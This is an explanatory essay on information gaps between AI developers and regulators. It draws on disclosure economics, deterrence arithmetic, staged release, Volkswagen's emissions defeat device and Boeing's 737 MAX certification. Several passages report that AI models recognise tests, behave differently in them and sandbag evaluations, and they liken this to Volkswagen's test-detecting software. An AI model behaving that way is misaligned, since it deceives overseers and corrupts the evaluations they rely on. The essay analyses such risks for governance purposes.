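# Information asymmetries between AI developers, regulators and others, and their effect on risk mitigation

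## What developers know, what overseers know, and why safeguards depend on the difference

An information asymmetry exists when one party to a decision knows relevant facts that another party lacks. In artificial intelligence (AI), the better-informed party is usually the developer, the company that trains a model. The other party is often an overseer, anyone outside the company whose task is to check it, such as a regulator, an auditor or a government institute. Most of the current debate concerns frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws define them by the computing power used in training and sometimes by revenue.

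The asymmetry matters for safety because many mitigations work only if someone outside the company has certain information. A mitigation is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this narrow definition from product-safety standards and excludes steps that only move a loss from one party to another. Regulators of cars, aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants faced the same asymmetry long before AI companies did, and proposals for AI often borrow their solutions.

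There is also much that neither overseers nor developers know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats these "gaps in scientific understanding" as a separate obstacle. They cover questions developers cannot answer with present methods, such as which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, why a model gave a particular output, and whether it will reliably avoid a given harmful act. Information asymmetries concern what developers do know, such as what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal evaluations. Those asymmetries would remain even if the scientific gaps were closed.

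Compulsory disclosure helps only where the developer has the answer. A regulator that orders a company to hand over its evaluation results also gets any mistakes in them, and mistakes are likely. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them, and that in experiments models have performed worse on evaluations than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. A company whose model does this can report its results in good faith and still mislead everyone, including itself. That problem calls for better tests rather than a stricter reporting law. In practice, the line between what a company withholds and what it doesn't know is a little blurred, because it can choose not to run a test and so remain as ignorant as everyone else.

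### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Developers have four kinds of information that overseers lack: which systems exist, what tests found, whether safeguards are in place, and what has gone wrong.

Regulators may not know which AI systems exist, because companies can use models internally before or without public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a released product produces signals whether or not its maker cooperates, because users report problems, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors examine it. A model that only employees use produces none of these signals. It may also be riskier than a released model, since companies often run "helpful-only" variants internally, which comply with any request, and may give internal systems access to proprietary code or the ability to launch training runs.

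The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, shows how a lack of information can weaken a strong regulatory power. The bill would let regulators request code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would already need to know which company to investigate. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register, which, as Kwon and Casper read it, identifies the companies but not the systems they use internally. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular because regulators would need to use their oversight powers to get the information they need to start using them.

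Test results are easier to ask for, because everyone knows that frontier developers test their models. Developers include some of their findings in a model report, a document they publish or file with a regulator that covers one model's test results, risks and safeguards. Selective reporting, which means publishing favourable results and omitting unfavourable ones, is hard to detect from the report because every figure may be true and outsiders cannot see which tests were left out. Even a complete list of scores would be hard to interpret without the methods. The outcome of red-teaming, where evaluators attack a system as an adversary would, depends on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. If a developer reports only that its red team found nothing serious, readers cannot tell whether specialists spent a month testing the model or an afternoon.

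Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that describes how the company assesses severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks describe what a company intends to do, but only people inside the company can tell whether the content filter is running, whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts, or whether a recent reorganisation left the security team half-staffed.

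The last kind concerns incidents, in which a system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, and near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Public records of both are limited. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, all about tangible harms from deployed systems. It did not track near misses or vulnerabilities.

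Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, group test results and incidents together under "risks and harms". One reason to separate the two is that a regulator can ask for a test result, because the test happened on a known date and someone wrote it down. An incident is unexpected, and if nobody outside the developer felt its effects, the regulator does not know there is anything to ask about.

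### Who lacks the knowledge, and why developers keep it back

Regulators are the most clearly disadvantaged by these information gaps, and they may be unable to use the information they do receive. Kolt and colleagues say a government body is worth reporting to only if it has security good enough to hold sensitive files, staff who can interpret them, legal authority to act, and independence. They note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models.

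A deployer, an organisation that uses a system someone else developed, such as a hospital, has a more practical worry: it has to decide whether to rely on the thing. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, put a buyer's position into a standard formula,

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X),

where E(X) is the return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the spread of possible returns, λ is how much the buyer dislikes uncertainty, and RAV is what the investment is worth after that allowance. Take two systems that both promise a return of 100, and a buyer with λ = 0.5. If the first has a spread of 20, it is worth 90 to the buyer; if the second has a spread of 60, it is worth 70. A developer who could show that a system is reliable, and does not, therefore gives up some revenue. This creates commercial pressure to disclose, but only about risks that fall on the buyer. Harm to third parties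 enters the formula only if the buyer chooses to count it. Vendors also have a way round disclosure: Tomei and colleagues report that some AI service providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, in effect a promise to pay in place of an explanation.

Insurers struggle to price the risk of a system whose workings are opaque. If many clients build on the same model, one fault could also produce claims across several industries at once. Outside researchers cannot simply build their own copy to study. A state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. The public depends largely on what these other parties find out and share.

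Developers have several reasons for withholding information, some of them good. The most familiar is to protect trade secrets, since a description of training data or methods can save a competitor months of work. How far that argument should limit outside evaluators' access is disputed. Another reason is security. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous biological protocol is itself dangerous, and a government office that stores many such accounts becomes a target. To address this, Kolt and colleagues propose giving different recipients different amounts of detail. For instance, an incident report to other developers would describe the hazardous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

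Legal exposure is a different obstacle because the company fears the consequences of reporting honestly. An engineer's memo about a known weakness may later become evidence in a lawsuit. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a legal promise of reduced penalties for those who report promptly and fully. Companies also fear that reporting will damage their reputation, and that competitors will stay quiet while they disclose. To address the fear about competitors, Kolt and colleagues propose giving developers access to others' safety information only if they contribute their own.

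Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate grounds for keeping training data private, but observe that the same privacy can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Honest and dishonest companies can both cite trade secrets, and an outsider cannot tell from that explanation whether a company is hiding misuse.

### What each safeguard needs someone outside to know

Economists divide information asymmetries into hidden information and hidden action. Hidden information is a fact that one party already knows but the other does not when it makes a decision, such as a bad test result that the developer has not disclosed when the regulator approves the model. Hidden action is conduct after the decision that the other party cannot observe. For example, the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, wins approval, and then cuts the monitoring team.

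The distinction matters because a document can settle a question of hidden information, if someone checks it, but can settle one of hidden action only briefly, since a developer may change what it does after the document is written. Kwon and Casper make a related criticism of periodic assessment of internal models. Engineers continually retrain and reconnect these models, with no release date to prompt a new check, and under the European rules the provider decides which changes are material enough to need one. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee, are attractive largely because they can notice changes as they happen.

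Different mitigations need different parts of the missing knowledge.

| Mitigation | What someone outside must know | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold: a limit that triggers extra safeguards once a model passes it | How the model did on the relevant tests, and how the developer ran them | The developer alone decides whether the model has reached the limit |
| Penalty for omitting a required safeguard | Whether the safeguard is working on an ordinary day | Omission costs less than compliance |
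| Certification | Whether the version on the certificate is the version in use, and whether the test can be gamed | The certificate describes something nobody runs |
| A deployer's own safeguards | Error rates in the deployer's setting, and known ways of failing | Staff trust outputs they should check |
| Emergency response | That an incident has begun, and which systems it involves | Responders start late, or look in the wrong place |

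Risk thresholds are perhaps the clearest case, since many safety frameworks rest on them. In a typical commitment, a developer promises that if its model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, it will not release the model without certain protections. The developer writes the condition, runs the test and reads the result. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release.

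Certification brings in a second reviewer to narrow this information gap, but the reviewer is not always independent. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's own staff perform checks on the regulator's behalf. Even an independent certifier can choose a measure that a clever provider will get around. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyses regulation in which providers know more than regulators, who see only a limited sample of a system's behaviour. It finds that some morally appealing measures, such as accuracy for the worst-served group of users, can be gamed by randomisation.

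Suppose, to use an example that is not from the paper, that the rule demands at least 70% accuracy for every group. One model scores 95% for group A and 50% for group B, and a second model scores the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each query to one of the two at random scores 72.5% for both groups and passes. To prevent this, a regulator can choose a different measure, or draw the rule so conservatively that it also shuts out some compliant providers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* also warns that putting the burden of proof on providers may raise the cost of entry and favour large incumbents.

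### When a penalty deters

The link between information and punishment comes out in simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the probability that a regulator audits a company, *d* the probability that an audit detects a missing safeguard, *F* the fine, and *C* the cost of the safeguard. A company that cares only about money will install the safeguard if

*a* × *d* × *F* > *C*.

If a regulator audits one company in ten and an audit catches a missing safeguard half the time, a company that omits the safeguard has a 5% chance of being caught. California's frontier AI law allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty is at most $50,000. If the safeguard costs $10 million, omitting it saves the company far more than the expected penalty. The fine would have to exceed $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05) to deter the omission.

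The necessary fine falls quickly as the regulator's information improves. If the regulator audits every company and still catches half the omissions, the fine must be $20 million. If the audits catch every omission, it falls to $10 million, but no further. Even with perfect inspection, a $1 million fine does not deter a company from omitting a $10 million safeguard, so better inspection and larger fines can substitute for each other only up to a point.

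The calculation leaves out reputation, liability and conscience. A company that skips a safeguard may lose customers after an accident or pay damages to the victims, and some of its engineers may refuse to go along. These pressures probably explain why companies spend far more on safety than expected fines would justify. Of the three, only conscience works without informed outsiders, because reputation suffers only if people learn what happened, and liability requires a court to connect the harm to the missing safeguard. Bengio and colleagues note that such harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because full information about companies' risk management is not public.

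### Taxing the harm, and what staged release adds

A regulator could charge companies for the harm they cause instead of mandating safeguards, and let each company choose its own precautions. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, and a liability rule that makes a company pay for all the damage it causes works in much the same way. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in the economics preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show one way this approach fails, even though it seems to spare the regulator from having to know what happens inside the company.

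The model has one developer, many households and two periods. Households benefit from using the algorithm, but each additional user also imposes some harm on everyone else, and the size of that harm is initially unknown. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or to a limited group (beta testing). A larger group is more likely to yield information about the harm. In the second period, the developer releases the algorithm widely or withdraws it. Without regulation, the developer releases too readily because it bears little or none of the harm to society.

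If developer and regulator have the same expectations, a tax equal to whatever harm occurs makes the developer face society's costs as its own, so it chooses the amount of testing and release that society would choose. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, however, that developers are more optimistic than society. In an invented example, an algorithm will earn $50 million, equal to its full value to users. Society thinks there is a 10% chance that it causes $1 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million and the algorithm should stay off the market. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects a tax bill of only $10 million and releases the algorithm.

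The regulator might instead tax the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm. This comes closer, but the tax still needs to correct for two errors. An optimistic developer underestimates how much of the harm it will suffer itself. It also overestimates the chance that a beta test will lead to a worthwhile release, so it wants to test on too many people. The size of both errors depends on what the developer expects, which the regulator cannot observe. Asking the developer does not help, because it would pay less by claiming to be pessimistic. A single tax rate can still block a harmful release in the second period by taking away all the revenue, but in the first period it can only suit developers on average.

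Staged release with approval removes the regulator's need to know what developers privately expect. The regulator caps the number of users during a first test period, reviews the results, and then permits wide release or orders withdrawal. In the uncertain cases where the cap applies, every developer in the model would like to exceed it, whether optimistic or pessimistic, so all of them stop exactly at the cap and their private expectations no longer affect the outcome. The test also produces evidence that neither side had before. Guerreiro and colleagues see a voluntary version of this in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

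The result has limited scope because the information the regulator lacks in this model is the developer's honest opinion about an uncertain risk, not a secret test report. Guerreiro and colleagues state that a tax on actual harm performs well where developers simply know much more than regulators, disagree little with them and can be made to pay, because the party with the better information then has a reason to use it. Their case for staged release is strongest where disagreement is wide or where the damage could exceed what a company can pay. The second condition also undermines very large fines like the $200 million above, at least for smaller developers.

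The model makes two further assumptions. It measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs, which rules out an overcautious regulator, and it treats the outcome of the beta test as public. In reality, the developer may well run the test on its own servers and write up the findings. If the developer can leave out bad results, the regulator makes the second decision at the same disadvantage as the first.

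### Why silence does not always give a firm away

The economists Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under three conditions firms will reveal everything voluntarily, so overseers need not compel disclosure. Outsiders must know that each firm knows the quality of its own product, firms must be unable to lie (though they may stay silent), and disclosure must cost nothing.

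Suppose three firms have systems with safety scores of 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which firm has which, so they value any firm that stays silent at the average of the unpublished scores. If no firm publishes, customers value each at 60. The firm with 90 does better by publishing its score. The remaining scores then average 45, so the firm with 60 publishes too. Only the firm with 30 is left, and customers can infer its score even if it stays silent.

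Now suppose that disclosing lowers a firm's payoff by 20 through staff time, leaked secrets or legal risk. If all three firms start out silent, the best firm still gains by disclosing, since 90 − 20 = 70 is more than 60. The middle firm would get 60 − 20 = 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent. So only the best firm discloses, and customers cannot tell the other two apart. This outcome depends on what customers assume about silent firms. If they had treated every silent firm as a 30 from the beginning, the middle firm would have disclosed, because 40 is more than 30. A regulator who announces in advance that silence will count as the worst result can therefore get more disclosure from the same firms.

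Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, found a different weakness, which applies even when disclosure costs nothing. Outsiders may not know whether a firm has the information. Suppose that of every six firms, three have never measured their safety and the other three have scores of 90, 60 and 30. The firms with 90 and 60 publish. That leaves four silent firms: the three untested ones, worth 60 on average, and the one that knows its score is 30. Customers value each of the four at (3 × 60 + 30) ÷ 4 = 52.5. The firm that scored 30 is therefore valued 22.5 points above its score, because customers can't distinguish it from the untested firms.

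Frontier AI fits Dye's case better than Grossman's or Milgrom's, because nobody outside a developer has a full list of the tests it has run. Regulators could require companies to disclose whatever results they have, but Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A firm that suspects its score is 30 would do better to stay among the firms that have not tested. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify which tests a company must run, and the regulator has to know enough about the system to choose them.

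## Volkswagen and the emissions test its cars could recognise

From model year 2009 onwards, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that limited pollution during official emissions tests and let it rise on the road. Regulators had chosen the test themselves and specified it in detail, but because they also published it, Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise it.

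The mitigation was a legal limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), exhaust gases that help to form ozone. The limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre. No manufacturer could sell a car without a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and each application had to include results from the published test.

### How the software recognised the test

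In the laboratory, the car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a prescribed sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main US sequence, FTP-75, covers 17.8 km in 1,877 seconds, with an average speed of 34 km/h and a top speed of 91 km/h, and the room is kept at 20–30°C.

Fixed conditions make results comparable between cars and between laboratories, but they also make the test easy to identify. A car's computer continuously reads the car's speed to run the engine, and hardly any ordinary journey matches the test's half hour of prescribed speeds. A program that compares the car's speed with the prescribed speeds can therefore detect whether the car is being tested.

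The US Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment*, which charged six Volkswagen employees, describes software of this kind. Its claims about those employees are allegations, but the company itself pleaded guilty to using cheating software and concealing it from regulators, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. According to the indictment, engineers working on a new diesel for the US market in 2006 realised that they could not meet the coming emissions limit and still attract enough customers. They wrote a program that they called the "acoustic function" or "cycle beating", among other names. When it detected a test, the car ran in "dyno" mode and met the limit. The rest of the time, the car ran with much weaker emission controls.

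Some of the cars removed NOx with a lean NOx trap, which stores the gas and needs regular bursts of fuel-rich exhaust to clear it. Others injected a urea solution into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to break down the NOx. Prosecutors allege that Audi engineers set the software in the larger 3.0-litre engines to inject less urea on the road. This allowed longer intervals between services and a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the boot.

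The 2.0-litre cars could not stay in test mode, or "dyno" mode, for long without damage. In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen engineers suspected that the software was leaving some cars in this mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. The indictment alleges that two senior managers heard this explanation and encouraged further concealment.

US law already required Volkswagen to disclose such software. According to the company's plea agreement with the Justice Department, a manufacturer had to describe and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any part of the design that adjusts the emission controls in response to something it senses, such as speed or temperature. If a device weakened the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage, the EPA treated it as a defeat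 device and refused the certificate. Volkswagen did not disclose the software's purpose. Grossman's and Milgrom's argument that firms will reveal what they know assumes that firms cannot lie, but Volkswagen was able to.

The official checks on cars already sold would not have caught the lie either. US regulators tested cars that had been driven at least 50,000 miles, but on a dynamometer and against the same standards. In the penalty formula given earlier, the chance of an audit was high, but the chance that it would detect anything was close to zero.

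### The 2014 road study

The evidence came from outside the regulatory system. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. European researchers had already found diesel cars exceeding emissions limits on the road by an average of four to seven times. The university proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

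Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three vehicles for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They first checked each vehicle for fault codes and found none. They then put portable instruments on board and drove set routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one of the vehicles about 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

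Their report does not name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens. Both had the same 2.0-litre engine, one with a NOx trap and the other with urea treatment. The third vehicle, from another manufacturer, had a larger engine and also used urea treatment.

| Average NOx, g/km (multiple of the 0.043 limit) | Volkswagen with NOx trap | Volkswagen with urea treatment | Other manufacturer's vehicle |
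|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |
| Highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

Thompson and colleagues summarise these results as 15 to 35 times the limit for the Volkswagen with the NOx trap and 5 to 20 times for the one with urea treatment. The limit is 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre, so a car at 35 times the limit emits about 1.5 grams per kilometre.

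The Los Angeles street route follows, with small changes, the route from which regulators developed the FTP-75 test. On roughly the streets the test was meant to represent, the Volkswagen with the NOx trap emitted about 45 times as much as it had in the laboratory. The laboratory figure also includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, while the cars began the road routes warm. This difference alone should have made the road figure lower.

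The other manufacturer's vehicle stayed close to the limit on most routes, which suggests that a diesel with urea treatment could nearly meet the limit in ordinary driving. But it reached about ten times the limit in the hills, so a high reading on one route was not proof of cheating. The Volkswagen with the NOx trap emitted 0.41 g/km on one highway run and 0.81 g/km on another, when it met rush-hour traffic and its soot filter went through a cleaning cycle. Because they had tested only three vehicles, Thompson and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about diesels in general.

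The researchers could measure the gap but had no way to establish its cause, which people at Volkswagen could have explained. They suggested that the Volkswagen with urea treatment might have done so much worse than the other urea vehicle because of a different control strategy, a different type of catalyst, a catalyst that was too small, or sparing use of urea to make each tank last longer. The last explanation resembles what prosecutors later alleged about the 3.0-litre engines.

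### How California obtained the admission

The results led US regulators to question Volkswagen, which carried out a recall that was supposed to reduce emissions. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then retested the cars and found that the recall had not solved the problem. Volkswagen's explanation could not account for the remaining discrepancy. If CARB had closed the matter when Volkswagen announced its repair, the software would probably have stayed hidden for longer.

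Volkswagen admitted to CARB and the EPA on 3 September 2015 that its 2.0-litre cars contained a defeat device (CARB, 2015). That was nearly 16 months after the date on the road study. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the cars' emissions in normal driving at up to 40 times the standard.

The notice covered roughly 499,000 cars in the United States, and the software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US count rose after regulators looked at the 3.0-litre engines, and a civil complaint in January 2016 covered nearly 600,000 vehicles (Congressional Research Service, 2016). In June 2016 the authorities announced a partial settlement of $14.7 billion. The possibility of such a penalty had not deterred engineers who expected the official test never to expose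 them.

### Road tests, disclosure and checks on cars already sold

Regulators responded first by making the test harder to predict. CARB said in a statement that it had told manufacturers it would use enhanced procedures on modern diesel cars, including to check whether the cars still met the limits they were certified to meet. The EPA also wrote to manufacturers that it was adding evaluations designed to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

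By 2 November 2015, CARB had tested an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg using both its new screening and the standard cycles. Regulators then alleged that 3.0-litre cars from model years 2014 to 2016 also had defeat devices, with emissions up to nine times the standard. Volkswagen's admission in September had covered only the 2.0-litre engines, so a regulator that relied on the company's disclosures would have missed the 3.0-litre cars.

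Europe was already considering a different kind of test before the scandal. Thompson and colleagues describe two options that a European Commission working group favoured for approving new cars, which were to generate a random sequence of speeds in the laboratory or to measure emissions on the road with portable instruments. A random sequence stops software from matching the car's speed to a published one, but the software can still detect a laboratory test from other clues, such as a steering wheel that never turns. A road test removes most of these clues, but its results vary with hills, traffic and weather.

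The working group had data on road emissions. ICCT (2014) assembled measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 6,400 km, and nearly all the parties that supplied the European data were taking part in the group. Some participants therefore knew that laboratory results were a poor predictor of emissions on the road, but they had no rule that made road results binding.

Volkswagen still had to repair the cars with defeat devices, and regulators had to check the repairs. In January 2016 CARB rejected the company's recall plan for the 2.0-litre cars (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). CARB and the EPA later approved a modification, at first only for a limited group of cars from model year 2015. Meanwhile the EPA refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels. The company could not sell them in the United States until the EPA was satisfied, which gave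 it a strong reason to provide information.

The plea agreement also required Volkswagen to accept an independent compliance monitor for three years. The Justice Department chose the monitor from candidates the company proposed, and could reject them all. To discourage the monitor from going easy on a future employer, the agreement barred Volkswagen from discussing a job with the monitor during the term, or hiring the monitor for at least two years afterwards. An exhaust test can show that a car pollutes, but finding out whether engineers are again hiding things from the certification office takes someone with access to the company.

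### What counts as a defeat device

A road test can show that a car's emissions are higher than in the laboratory, but whether that breaks the law depends on how the law defines a defeat device. England's High Court gave a narrow answer in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) on 10 July 2026, after a trial that began in October 2025. About 1.6 million claimants had sued a range of carmakers. Volkswagen is a defendant in the wider litigation, but the 20 sample vehicles at this trial came from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026).

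The judge, Lady Justice Cockerill (2026), said the legislation defines a defeat device "less than helpfully". She held that such a device must sense some feature of the test and have the purpose of making the emission controls work better in response. Evidence that a control strategy worked less well outside test conditions was not enough. Both sides agreed that the cars, built between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the test limits outside the test. On this reading, a car could lawfully emit far more on the road than in the laboratory, provided nobody had designed it to detect the test and control emissions better in response.

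This makes a manufacturer's private knowledge more important, because measuring a car's emissions does not reveal the manufacturer's intentions. The claimants also had to prove that a strategy reduced the effectiveness of the emission controls. The High Court thought desk analysis without test data would usually be insufficient to prove this, but it found none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx entirely satisfactory. It put the burden on manufacturers only after claimants had proved that a defeat device existed. The manufacturer would then have to show that an exception applied, such as preventing immediate damage to the engine.

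The court rejected most of the main allegations. But it made adverse findings on a coolant-temperature device in some Mercedes cars, which an update had removed in December 2015, and on a fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. It added that under a broader definition it would have found more defeat devices, including some in each lead manufacturer's cars. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm acting for claimants, pointed out that the judge had declined to follow several decisions of the European Union's highest court, so British law now differs from that in much of Europe. Mercedes, Peugeot's parent company Stellantis and the claimants' lawyers all said they were considering appeals. The court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 on the consequences of any breaches, including damages.

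The litigation did make some information public. Before the 2025 trial, another High Court judge, Mr Justice Constable, allowed the public to read court papers containing the parameters and values that manufacturers use to regulate their emission controls. Duane Morris' *English court gives green light for public to access unredacted pleadings* reports that he found "no proper justification" for redacting them. Researchers can compare such settings with road measurements, which the West Virginia team could not do in 2014. But the settings became public about a decade after many of the cars were sold, and only because claimants had gone to court.

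### The comparison with AI tests

Bengio and colleagues describe AI models that behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, much as Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that switched modes and could have described it to the EPA, but in an AI model the difference can emerge in training without anyone programming it. A rule that required intention, as the High Court's definition does, would not cover behaviour that emerged this way. Outside testers could still compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia team found the gap in Volkswagen's emissions before they knew the cause.

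## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had handed much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing itself, whereas the regulator that Volkswagen deceived had designed the emissions test and could run it. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of weaknesses in a flight-control function but did not report them. The function later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

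### How delegated certification works

US law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified people in industry, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explains in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that delegation helps the FAA's limited staff cover more work and draws on the manufacturer's knowledge of its own product. Under the present system, which the FAA created in 2005, a company runs a unit of "authorized representatives" who stay on its payroll but represent the FAA when they check a design against the rules. The FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and to review novel or safety-critical ones itself.

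In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

Staff numbers help to explain this. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers. The Transportation Department's Inspector General had warned in October 2015 that the FAA lacked an effective staffing model for this kind of oversight.

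Most aviation authorities delegate, and the review team held that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The industry's record supports this view, with about one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. If the FAA did every check itself, it would need far more engineers and would still rely on Boeing to explain the design. On the MAX, however, the team found that the FAA knew too little about one function to judge whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

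Delegation also depends on whether representatives can speak freely. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives had to try to resolve concerns inside Boeing's unit first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact FAA engineers directly only on technical questions about how to show compliance, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit.

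### MCAS and the redesign that key FAA staff missed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again after the pilots corrected it.

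Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Flight tests then showed poor handling near a stall, where the wing loses lift, and in March 2016 Boeing managers approved extending MCAS to low speeds. Dominic Gates reported in the Seattle Times in March 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing gave the FAA put the limit on each tail movement at 0.6 degrees, whereas the finished aircraft allowed 2.5.

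Boeing did not update its safety assessment after this change. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the assessment covered the software requirements only up to revision C, while the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore required no new analysis. The Inspector General reported in June 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the redesign, but that key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. The FAA had at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them. The review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. This judgement was made with hindsight, but comparing several sensors was already a standard way to guard against a faulty one.

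Boeing employees had a reason to play down MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. There is also a more innocent explanation. According to the technical review, Boeing engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it.

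Some of the missing information did not reach senior people at Boeing either. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and colleagues discounted concerns that a representative raised in 2016 about faulty readings and repeated activation. The MAX's chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the House committee that he did not know at the time that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly. A disclosure rule that relied on his signature would not have revealed either fact.

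Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's claims about Boeing's motives deserve more caution than its technical findings, many of which the international team reached separately.

### The four-second assumption

Boeing relied mainly on pilots to notice the tail moving and correct it if MCAS had a fault. FAA guidance for test flights allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and Boeing assumed that airline pilots would also respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, so the tail would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which Boeing expected pilots to overcome.

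The table applies the same speed to the two limits that Gates reported, for a single activation.

| Time before the pilot reacts | Tail movement, 0.6-degree limit | Tail movement, 2.5-degree limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.5 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| 4 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

The redesign made the assumption about pilots' reaction time matter far more. Under the original limit, the tail moved no further if a pilot took longer than four seconds to react, but after the redesign it moved more than twice as far if the pilot took ten seconds instead of four.

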